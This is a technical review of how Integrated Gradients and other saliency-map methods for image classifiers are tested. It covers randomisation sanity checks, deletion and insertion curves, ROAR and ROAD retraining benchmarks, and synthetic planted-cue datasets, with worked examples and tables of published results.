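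$$\log|\mathrm{IG}_i| = \log|x_i - x'_i| + \log|\bar g_i| .$$

If two networks' average gradients are unrelated to each other and to the image, the logarithms of their attributions have a correlation of $V/(V+W)$, where $V$ is the variance of the image term and $W$ that of the gradient term. $V$ is 1 if brightness is spread evenly between black and white, and $W$ is $\pi^2/8$, or about 1.23, if the average gradients follow a normal distribution around zero. The correlation is then about 0.45, even though the average gradients are unrelated and hardly any pixel is exactly black.

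The point about signs also helps less if the display hides them, as many do by showing absolute values. Sundararajan and colleagues scaled the brightness of the original pixels by their attributions, which brings the image in a second time. The multiplication in IG is not a mistake, since a pixel that is the same in the image and the baseline cannot have contributed to the difference in output between them. But it means that the bird has to be visible in the map, so its outline is not evidence that the network has learned anything about birds.

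### The comparison with edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector needs no network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. The edge detector often marked the features that a person would expect a classifier to use, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that such a picture invites confirmation bias. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps closest to the edge detector's output, as measured by SSIM.

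"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" analyses a network with a single 3-by-3 filter to find out where the edges in the maps come from. The network applies the filter at every position in the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. The derivative with respect to a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect the pixel to active ReLUs. In an area of even brightness, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the derivative is constant. At an edge, some ReLUs switch off and the derivative changes.

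We can see this in a single row of pixels with brightness 1 on the left and 0.2 on the right. The filter has arbitrary weights of −1, 0.5 and 1 for a pixel's left neighbour, the pixel itself and its right neighbour. Its result is positive far from the edge, so the ReLU is active there, but negative at the two pixels next to the edge, where the ReLU is off.

| | Bright area | Second-last bright pixel | Last bright pixel | First dim pixel | Second dim pixel | Dim area |
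|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Although the filter is untrained, the gradient differs from its usual value only around the edge. Darkening the whole row doesn't change which ReLUs are active, so the average gradient used by IG equals the gradient at the image, and each attribution is that gradient times the pixel's brightness. The IG map therefore shows both the edge and the difference in brightness between the two sides. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in networks with many layers, but they proved it only for this network.

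The comparison is good evidence against judging maps by their looks, but weaker evidence that a method ignores the network. The gradient also marks edges in this small network, but passes the weight test on large ones. A trained classifier may also rely on edges, and a faithful map would then have to show them.

### Newer results

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which proposes a new family of attribution methods, repeats the weight test on three ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The comparison uses 565 photographs from 50 classes and a black baseline for IG. The figures below compare each trained network's maps with those of a copy whose weights are nearly all random.

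| Network | IG, unsigned rank correlation | IG, HOG | Gradient, unsigned rank correlation | Gradient, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.272 | 0.362 | −0.003 | 0.041 |

IG keeps more structure than the plain gradient on every network, and on ResNet-50 no other method scores higher on either measure. On the other two networks, some methods score higher than IG, which is worse. A version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation scores 0.341 and 0.457 on VGG-16, and the new family's basic version scores 0.454 and 0.469 on ViT-B/16.

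IG's rank correlations are well below 1, so the maps change a great deal. The correlations are also below the 0.45 that multiplication by the image alone could produce in the calculation above, so they don't require any similarity between the networks' gradients. The table leaves out signed correlations, on the grounds that sign conventions may differ between the original and the randomised network, so it covers only the half of the 2018 result that was unfavourable to IG. The randomisation was also incomplete, because the copies kept their trained normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, and the transformer kept some of its attention weights.

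Binder and colleagues (2023) criticised the test. *Playing the Network Backward* summarises their finding that similarity scores can stay deceptively high because structure from the input and the scale of the network's internal signals survive top-down randomisation. The layers nearest the image keep their trained weights until the last steps of the cascade, so the network still responds to much the same edges and textures, and a map that reflects this activity may look similar for a legitimate reason. The objection is strongest in the middle of the cascade, but the input also shapes the signals in a fully random network. The 2026 comparison leaves out SSIM for this reason.

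Measurements in the same work show that randomisation can almost completely change the backward calculation behind two related kinds of map while the maps remain similar. The sensitivity to the weights is therefore lost when the calculation is turned into a picture. The same happens with IG in the linear model, where new weights change every $\bar g_i$ and the image is still visible. But a user sees only the picture, and according to the paper, a map of this kind is still unsuitable for debugging a model.

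IG did better in a test outside image classification. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) compared the IG maps of a trained weather-forecasting network with those of randomised copies. The trained network's maps were less similar to the copies' maps than the copies' maps were to each other. The researchers used Pearson correlation because the many near-zero attributions in their maps would have inflated a rank correlation, as the black pixels do in the example. Their baseline was the average climate, so a zero attribution did not mean a dark pixel. The result shows that IG can pass this kind of test, but not that it would pass on photographs with a black baseline.

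### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may cause some of the failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network preserves the structure of its input, its map will highlight the digit, and so will a perfect map of a good classifier. We therefore can't judge the method by the similarity between the two maps. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem, since they tend to show one object in the centre.

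They treat the task as a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses. They propose averaging the difference between the trained network's maps and the random network's maps over several tasks, including artificial ones where a trained network should rely on something else.

They tried this with the gradient and Guided Backpropagation. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to spot the deletion. For intact digits, Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 got about 77% of the test pairs right. Its maps had positive scores only on the photograph that mattered, whereas a random network's maps covered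 both. Guided Backpropagation passed these tests as well as the gradient did.

This only partly weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation. Responding to the network sometimes is a low standard for a method to meet, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that their corrected test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Their argument explains why a visible digit in an IG map need not be a mistake, but IG still multiplies by the image in every task. With the espresso and the baboon, IG would keep the baboon out of the map only if the average gradients across it were small. Yona and Greenfeld did not test IG, so their experiments don't show whether they are.

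The results also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues ran both tests on networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. They compared IG and Guided Backpropagation, each with and without SmoothGrad, and scored by eye how much the maps changed when the weights became random, with higher scores for more change.

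| Detector | IG | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5 | 1 |

SmoothGrad did not change the scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method has nothing to modify and behaves like the plain gradient. None of the methods failed the label test, which used sonar images of marine debris. The weight test is only a rough guide because it relied on 15 detections and subjective ratings, but it does show that a result from one network may not hold for another.

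### Variation between training runs

Both tests compare a good network with a bad one. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, compared good networks with each other. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and in random choices during training, such as the order of the images. All reached a validation accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%.

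For each image, they calculated the average $\mu$ of the 30 gradient maps and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel across the maps. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

where the bars denote the length of a map treated as a list of numbers. The ratio averaged about 0.59 on Imagenette, and between 0.44 and 0.59 across their datasets, so the variation between networks was larger than what they had in common. We can turn this into an expected similarity between two networks. If each map is the shared average plus independent noise, the cosine similarity of two maps, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones, is about

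$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2} = \frac{0.59^2}{1 + 0.59^2} \approx 0.26 .$$

Woerl and colleagues chose their examples for their variability, and in some of them the differences were large enough to change the interpretation. For a picture of a golf ball, the areas that stood out barely overlapped.

In a separate comparison, fixing the starting weights raised the ratio from 0.694 to 0.830, but the maps still highlighted different places, so the other random choices during training must also contribute. The maps tended to vary more for deeper networks and less for wider ones. These figures are for gradients, but Woerl and colleagues report that IG, SHAP and DeepLIFT are also affected and that such methods can be even noisier than the gradient.

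They call the variation noise because they are interested in the data. A researcher might train a classifier on tissue samples to find out which features predict tumour growth. The network is only a tool for this, so anything that depends on its starting weights is a nuisance. Averaging the maps of a few dozen networks removes most of this variation.

An average of several networks' maps can mislead someone who wants to explain one particular network. Two networks with the same accuracy may have learned to use different cues. One may recognise a golf ball by its dimples and the other by the grass around it. Each map would be right about its own network, and the average would describe neither. IG's implementation invariance axiom gives some support to this reading, because two IG maps for the same image, baseline and class can differ only if the networks compute different functions. But the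 functions may differ only trivially. Small ripples in a function can change its derivatives a lot while hardly affecting its output. Attributions can then move from one pixel to another even though both networks would respond in much the same way if someone covered the ball.

This also changes what passing the weight test means. If the gradient maps of two good networks have so little in common, it is not surprising that a good network's map differs from a random network's. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights, but the weights contain accidents of training as well as what the network has learned. To tell whether two different maps reflect two different ways of recognising a golf ball, researchers have to cover the dimples or the grass and run both networks again.

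## Whether removing the highlighted pixels changes the prediction

Covering the dimples of a golf ball and running the network again tests one feature. Researchers usually test a whole map at once by removing pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and measuring how the output changes. If the network relies on the highly scored pixels, the output should fall faster than when pixels are removed in random order.

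### Deletion and insertion curves

The best-known removal tests are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised in 2018. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels, or small square patches of pixels, from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top few percent with a fixed value such as black, and record the network's score for the class that the map explains.
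3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the score against the share of the image removed and compute the area under the curve. A small area is good, because it means the score fell early.

Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Here a large area under the score curve is good, because the score should recover early.

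Suppose an image has four patches and the network gives it a score of 0.9 for "dog". Map A ranks the patches 1, 2, 3, 4, and map B ranks them in the opposite order.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, map A's order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score, map B's order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area under a step is a quarter of the average of the scores at its two ends. The areas are

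$$\tfrac14(0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.325 \;\text{ for A}, \qquad \tfrac14(0.9 + 0.85 + 0.6 + 0.25) = 0.65 \;\text{ for B},$$

so map A wins. Its insertion curve needs no new runs of the network. Restoring patch 1 to a blank image gives the same picture as removing patches 4, 3 and 2, which scored 0.4. The whole insertion curve for A is B's deletion curve read backwards, with an area of 0.65. When both tests use the same replacement value, a map's insertion score is thus the deletion score of its reversed ranking. Deletion checks whether the network needs the top pixels, and insertion checks whether it can do without the bottom ones.

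### Damage or lost evidence

A network trained on ordinary photographs had no training images with a third of their pixels blacked out. Its score may drop because the removed pixels contained evidence it relied on, or because the altered image is unlike its training data. Both tests break the usual assumption that training and test data follow the same distribution, as *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) points out. Sundararajan and colleagues had turned to axioms partly because of the difficulty of separating these two causes.

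Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% on intact test images to 0.5% on the altered ones. New copies of ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the evidence was still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

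Comparing each map's removal order with a random one partly corrects for this damage, since random removal damages the image too. But scattered dots and a solid hole may disturb a network to different degrees even if they cover the same area.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), around the retraining step:

1. Train a network on the original images and compute a map for every training and test image.
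2. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels in the ranking with the average colour value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and do the same for a random ranking.

The new network has learned that the filler carries no information, so a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried some. Removing the pixels that a good ranking places highest lowers accuracy more than removing pixels at random.

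They trained five ResNet-50 networks for every combination of method, removal level and dataset. The datasets were ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They computed IG with a black baseline and 25 steps. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset (accuracy on intact images) | Ranking | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
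| ImageNet (76.68) | IG | 73.17 | 72.72 | 72.03 | 71.68 | 68.20 |
| | Random | 72.65 | 71.02 | 69.13 | 67.06 | 63.53 |
| Birdsnap (66.65) | IG | 64.79 | 64.91 | 64.12 | 63.64 | 60.30 |
| | Random | 60.11 | 55.65 | 51.10 | 46.45 | 38.12 |
| Food 101 (84.54) | IG | 84.01 | 83.95 | 83.78 | 83.52 | 80.87 |
| | Random | 80.66 | 78.30 | 75.80 | 72.98 | 68.37 |

IG did worse than the random ranking in all fifteen comparisons. Removing the half of each bird photograph that IG scored highest lowered the new network's accuracy by 2.5 points, while removing a random half lowered it by 15.6. An edge detector, which uses no information about the network, also did better than IG on all three datasets. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation also did poorly, but some methods that average many squared noisy maps, including IG maps, did much better than the random ranking.

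A meaningless ranking should only tie with a random one, so it is odd for a ranking to do worse. The sign of the attributions explains part of this. ROAR ranks pixels from the most positive attribution to the most negative, so the last tenth have strongly negative attributions, and pixels with attributions near zero are in the middle. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the top tenth of the pixels. On Birdsnap, networks trained on IG's top tenth reached 62.64% accuracy, those trained on its bottom tenth reached 60.30%, and those trained on a random tenth reached about 38%. Both ends of the ranking are therefore more informative than a random sample.

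When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, so that only their size counted, IG did slightly better than random. The result with signed attributions is therefore partly due to ranking strongly negative pixels as the least important, which is questionable. But the improvement over random is still small for a method that has access to the trained network.

### What a failure in ROAR means

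ROAR uses the original network to make the maps, but measures accuracy on new networks trained on images with the highlighted pixels removed. It therefore doesn't test how removing those pixels affects the network that the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes different baselines for attribution, concludes that ROAR is more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues concede that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original network too. This argument doesn't apply to IG's result, because accuracy hardly falls and the removed pixels may have been either useless or replaceable.

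Hooker and colleagues use an artificial dataset to argue for retraining, but it also shows a drawback of retraining. Only 4 of its 16 features carry information about the label, and all 16 contain the same noise in different amounts. A bad ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly as these features are removed, so the ranking looks good. With retraining, accuracy stays level until all 12 (75% of the features) are gone, which shows that the ranking is bad.

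But the original model, a linear one fitted by least squares, does give the uninformative features nonzero weights, because they help it subtract the shared noise. In a smaller version of the example, one feature is signal plus noise, another is the noise alone, and the model takes the difference. The noise is unrelated to the label, yet the model's output gets worse without it. The test without retraining therefore measures what the model uses, while ROAR measures what is informative in the data. The first matters more for explaining a particular network.

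Redundancy is a separate problem, because if two parts of an image carry the same information, as in the "or" model, a network retrained without one can use the other, even if the original network relied heavily on the missing part. Photographs are highly redundant, as the 63.53% accuracy with a tenth of the pixels shows. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy under IG's ranking did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor ROAR result for IG on CIFAR-10, and takes it as a sign that satisfying axioms such as completeness is no substitute for benchmarks.

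Hooker and colleagues answer that testing at several levels of removal would reveal redundancy, because accuracy would drop suddenly once the last copy was removed. This works if the ranking places all the copies high enough to be removed before the test stops. But redundancy also affects the random ranking, so it doesn't explain on its own why IG does worse than random.

### When the holes reveal the class

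Another explanation is that the pattern of removed pixels carries information about the class. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect map marks the object, and ROAR paints over it. The retrained network can still get every answer right by detecting which side is painted over, so ROAR gives the perfect map the worst possible score. A random ranking avoids this problem because its pattern of removed pixels looks alike for both classes.

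Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) use this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 only on masks, black-and-white images showing which pixels a map would remove. With masks from a smoothed version of IG, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

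They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $\tilde{x}$ the altered image. Then

$$I(\tilde{x};C) = I(\tilde{x};C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid \tilde{x}).$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. A tester wants to measure only $I(\tilde{x};C \mid M)$, the information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known. $I(M;C)$ is the information in the mask itself, which the last term cancels if the mask is hard to detect in the altered image. When the removed pixels are filled with a constant value, the mask is easy to detect, so the last term is close to zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information.

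### Filling the holes without retraining

Rong and colleagues therefore disguise the missing pixels by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. For example, if the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, they solve the equations for all of them together. They also add a little random noise so that a network doesn't recognise the averages.

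The altered images are more like those the original network was trained on, which reduces the need for retraining. Rong and colleagues call the test without retraining ROAD (RemOve And Debias). They used it to compare IG, Guided Backpropagation and three modified versions of each. With the new filler, the rankings of these methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-scoring were removed first. With a constant filler, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. ROAD also took less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

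Rong and colleagues compared IG with three modified versions by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and retraining the model. IG ranked first with the constant filler and second with the neighbour average, while one modified version rose from last to first with the same change of filler. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, IG ranked second with either filler. The comparison shows that a leak can overturn a ranking, but it doesn't show whether plain IG beats chance, because it only ranks versions of IG against each other.

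### The choice of filler

The breast MRI experiment of Poolpol and colleagues shows how much the filler matters even when the network and the maps stay the same. They tested four ways of removing patches. "Black" and "white" fill a patch with values ten standard deviations below and above the average brightness, outside the range of the test scans. The third uses the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the vision transformer and leaves the image unchanged. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random order and three methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients for the class.

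| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The random column suggests why the methods stand out from chance with attention masking but not with black patches. A three-class network that ignored its input would average about 0.333 over the classes, and black patches bring the random order close to that value. They disrupt the prediction wherever they fall, which leaves little room for one map to do better than another. The top-ranked method also switches between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, but their confidence intervals overlap, so this matters less than the change in the gap between the methods and random.

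Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely without introducing a strange value. But the method requires a transformer, and their evidence comes from a single network that classified 57% of 116 test scans correctly.

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) mostly replaced pixels with black, but the trends in their results stayed the same when they tried blur, noise and other fillers. This differs from the MRI finding, but the two may be compatible, because black is an ordinary value in a photograph, whereas the "black" used in the MRI experiment did not occur in any test scan.

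They also object to measuring only one class score. Someone who asks why a network predicted "husky" may want to know why it did not predict "Shih Tzu", and pointing to fur that both breeds share would not answer that. A standard deletion curve can still fall steeply for a map of the shared fur, since the network needs to recognise a dog before it can recognise a husky. For maps that explain a choice between two classes, they track the difference between the two class scores as they remove pixels.

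### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

The size and shape of the removed pieces also affect the result. Poolpol and colleagues list this among the choices that influence removal tests, but used patches throughout. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, isolated the effect by running ROAR with two rankings that have nothing to do with the network. One removed random single pixels and the other a random rectangle of the same total area. On CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, the accuracy of the retrained ResNet-50 was:

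| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't infer a whole missing head from the pixels around it. ROAR therefore scores a rectangle covering the head as an excellent explanation, even though the rectangle contains no information about the network.

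This puts IG at a disadvantage. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while IG and the other basic methods removed pixels scattered across the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* also suggests that Grad-CAM may have done well because its maps are smooth, and the paper's own method matched Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed too.

Song and colleagues tested the suspicion by blurring maps from several methods, including IG. In 81 comparisons over three datasets, blurring improved the ROAR score 76 times and the ROAD score 78 times. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the finished map. ROAD fills removed pixels with an average of their neighbours to hide where they were, but this restores a lone missing pixel much better than the centre of a large hole. Before blurring, the roughness of the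 masks alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

They also prove that a map can score better on ROAR while losing all connection to the network. In their example, an image has two pixels, of which the left equals the label and the right is random. A method marks the left pixel for some networks and the right pixel for others. Replacing its maps with a fixed map that always marks the left pixel improves the ROAR result, because the label is then removed every time. But the fixed map is the same for every network, so it would completely fail a test with random weights.

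A poor ROAR score is therefore weak evidence that the pixels IG highlights don't matter to the network. It more strongly suggests that removing isolated pixels, even well-chosen ones, takes little information out of a photograph. Anyone comparing IG with a coarse method such as Grad-CAM should first add up the attributions within patches of equal size, so that both methods remove pieces of the same shape.

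### Recent rankings

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared IG with thirteen established methods and the paper's own method, scoring images by patches. It ranked the methods on ten measures of faithfulness, all of which remove parts of the input without retraining, and averaged each method's ranks. Two of the networks were convolutional and one, DeiT, was a vision transformer. The images came from ImageNet and OCT, a set of cross-sectional scans of the retina.

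| Network | Images | IG, average rank | IG's place among 15 | Grad-CAM, average rank | Gradient, average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | ImageNet | 5.4 | 3rd | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| | OCT | 4.8 | 2nd | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | ImageNet | 7.0 | 7th | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| | OCT | 7.6 | 6th | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| DeiT (transformer) | ImageNet | 6.4 | 5th | 11.9 | 10.7 |
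| | OCT | 7.8 | 9th | 8.6 | 13.2 |

IG ranks near the top on ResNet50 and closer to the middle on EfficientNet and the transformer, DeiT. It beats the plain gradient everywhere and Grad-CAM in five of six cases. IG does much better here than in ROAR, but the comparison has no random ranking, and the networks were tested on images with missing parts without being trained on such images. DeepFaith itself comes first in every row, which is unsurprising because it was trained to do well on these measures. The ImageNet result for DeiT is less certain than the others because its detailed table in the appendix repeats the figures for EfficientNet on OCT.

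The 2026 experiment of Poolpol and colleagues does not update IG's place, because they did not test IG.

For ResNet50 on ImageNet, IG's rank varied widely across the ten measures. Four of them remove the highest-ranked patches first, and IG came first on three of these, including deletion, and second on the other. It came 11th on insertion, and last on a measure that removes the lowest-ranked patches first and checks how well the prediction survives. IG thus found patches that this network needed but was poor at identifying those it could do without. Because the ten measures include twice as many tests of the first ability as of the second, IG's average rank overstates its usefulness to anyone who wants a map to show which parts of an image are irrelevant.

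## Whether the map finds a cue the network is known to use

Removal tests can rank maps, but they provide no correct map to compare them with, because nobody knows in advance which parts of a photograph the network needs. Experimenters therefore plant a cue in the training images, such as a hospital tag that appears only on X-rays of one class, and train a network on them. They change the cue to confirm that the network uses it, then check whether the map marks it. Yona and Greenfeld used the same idea with paired photographs, only one of which determined the label.

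### How to know what the network uses

The hardest step is confirming that the network relies on the planted cue, since it may ignore the cue if it can solve the task another way. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto pictures of sky and dogs onto pictures of bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the network still chose the animal paired with that background for 97% of the images, so the background alone was enough. They concluded that a correct map should mark the background and leave out the animal.

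In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They found that a network trained on these images is also highly accurate when it sees only the animal. The animal and the background would then work like the two inputs of the "or" model, and a map that marks both could be right. Cutting out the animal doesn't resolve this either, because the hole still has the outline of a dog.

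Their own procedure makes the planted cue necessary for high accuracy. They keep each image's label with probability $r$, flip it otherwise, and then add the cue according to the new label. With two classes and $r = 0.5$, the new label is random and can't be predicted from the original picture. A network that ignores the cue therefore has an expected accuracy of 50%. On a test set of 200 images, the chance that such a network gets at least 190 right is below one in $10^{43}$, so a network with an accuracy of 95% must be using the cue.

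The absence of a cue can also be informative. If images of one class have a watermark at the top and those of the other have one at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the missing watermark at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where the cue could appear as part of the correct region.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, work almost entirely with synthetic images. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4). Any of the objects may be missing, so there are twelve combinations. A rule assigns each combination a label, and Kim and colleagues measure the network's accuracy on each combination separately. Since many combinations differ in only one object, a network that gets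 them all right must respond to each object as the rule prescribes. The lowest accuracy on any combination was 90%, and most were above 99%.

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) apply this kind of control to a task closer to real classification. They generated 50,500 images of 50 artificial bird species. Every species has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, so removing one of these parts never turns a bird into another species. The dataset includes exact outlines of the parts, so a tester can compare the effect of removing a part with the attribution that falls on it. This gives a separate result for each part, rather than the single result a planted tag gives.

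### Regions that cannot matter

A map should at least leave out regions that have no influence on the score. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) tested this in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, using two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs. In their DiFull test, they passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own classification step, so the score for the top-left photograph could not depend on the other three. The bottom-right photograph showed the same class as the top-left one, to detect methods that mark anything resembling the class.

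Their score for a map is

$$L = \frac{\text{positive attribution inside the target photograph}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}},$$

so a perfect map scores 1 and an even spread of attribution scores 0.25. IG's score was nearly perfect. It had to be, because the gradients for the disconnected photographs are zero, and the sensitivity axiom guarantees that IG gives them no attribution.

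The guarantee is still useful, because Grad-CAM lacks it. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole grid before weighting the feature maps, so it also marked the disconnected photograph of the same class. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests to deeper convolutional networks and found the same pattern. It also points out that disconnecting a region is cleaner than painting over it, since the shape and position of a painted patch can still influence the network.

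IG did much worse on ordinary grids, where the network processes all four photographs together. Each photograph shows a different class, and the network had recognised each one alone with a confidence of at least 0.99. At the pixel level, IG's positive attributions were nearly as likely to fall outside the target photograph as inside it. Some of the attribution outside the target may be correct. When a grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one can raise the score of the other, and a faithful map would show that.

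But Rao and colleagues also found that blurring the finished IG maps improved their scores greatly. With the widest blur, IG on the input pixels did better on VGG11 than Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer. The signs of the attributions can explain such an improvement. Suppose each photograph has 100 pixels. In the three other photographs, half the attributions are 1 and half are −1, while in the target half are 1.2 and half are −0.8. The score counts only positive values, so it is

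$$\frac{50 \cdot 1.2}{50 \cdot 1.2 + 150 \cdot 1} = \frac{60}{210} \approx 0.29 .$$

If we average each positive pixel with a negative neighbour, every pixel in the target gets 0.2 and every other pixel gets 0, so the score is now 1. Blurring has removed noise that hid a real difference between the regions. IG attributions may therefore be more trustworthy summed over a region than read pixel by pixel. The grids only support this for regions as large as a quarter of the image, and they don't show whether the attributions inside the correct photograph are in the right place.

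### Single cues

In the simpler SMERF tasks, the network relies on one object. Under one rule it outputs 1 if the large box is present, and under the other it outputs 1 for the letter B and 0 for A. Kim and colleagues score a map by the share of its total attribution that falls on the relevant objects, and count a share above 0.5 as a success. IG averaged above 0.5 for both rules, unlike the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation.

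For every method, including IG, the share of attribution on the relevant object fell when an irrelevant object was also in the image, although the network's rule had not changed. Only one variant of DeepLIFT succeeded on all combinations under both rules, so IG must have failed on at least one.

The black background also makes the task easier for IG than for the gradient because, as with the MNIST digits, all of IG's attribution must fall on the objects. Even a copy of the image would do well on some combinations. For example, if an image contains both boxes and no letter, the large box has 100 of the 116 white pixels, so a copy would place 86% of its brightness there. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method scored far below 0.5 on its worst combination, even for the simple rules.

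In the experiment with birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues measured the structural similarity between each map and a mask of the background. IG scored 0.70, the highest of 15 methods, compared with 0.62 for the gradient. With a second mask, which weights the background by the method's own map of the empty scene, IG scored 0.85, in the middle of a range from 0.78 to 0.98. This second score mainly measures whether a method treats the background the same way with and without an animal in front of it.

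These are good results for IG, but the comparison lacks a network that ignores the background. An IG map may show some of the sky whatever the network has learned. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) suggests that IG can also be improved. In that paper, a version of IG that averages the squared maps of noisy copies of the image did better than plain IG on a similar network with a known spurious cue.

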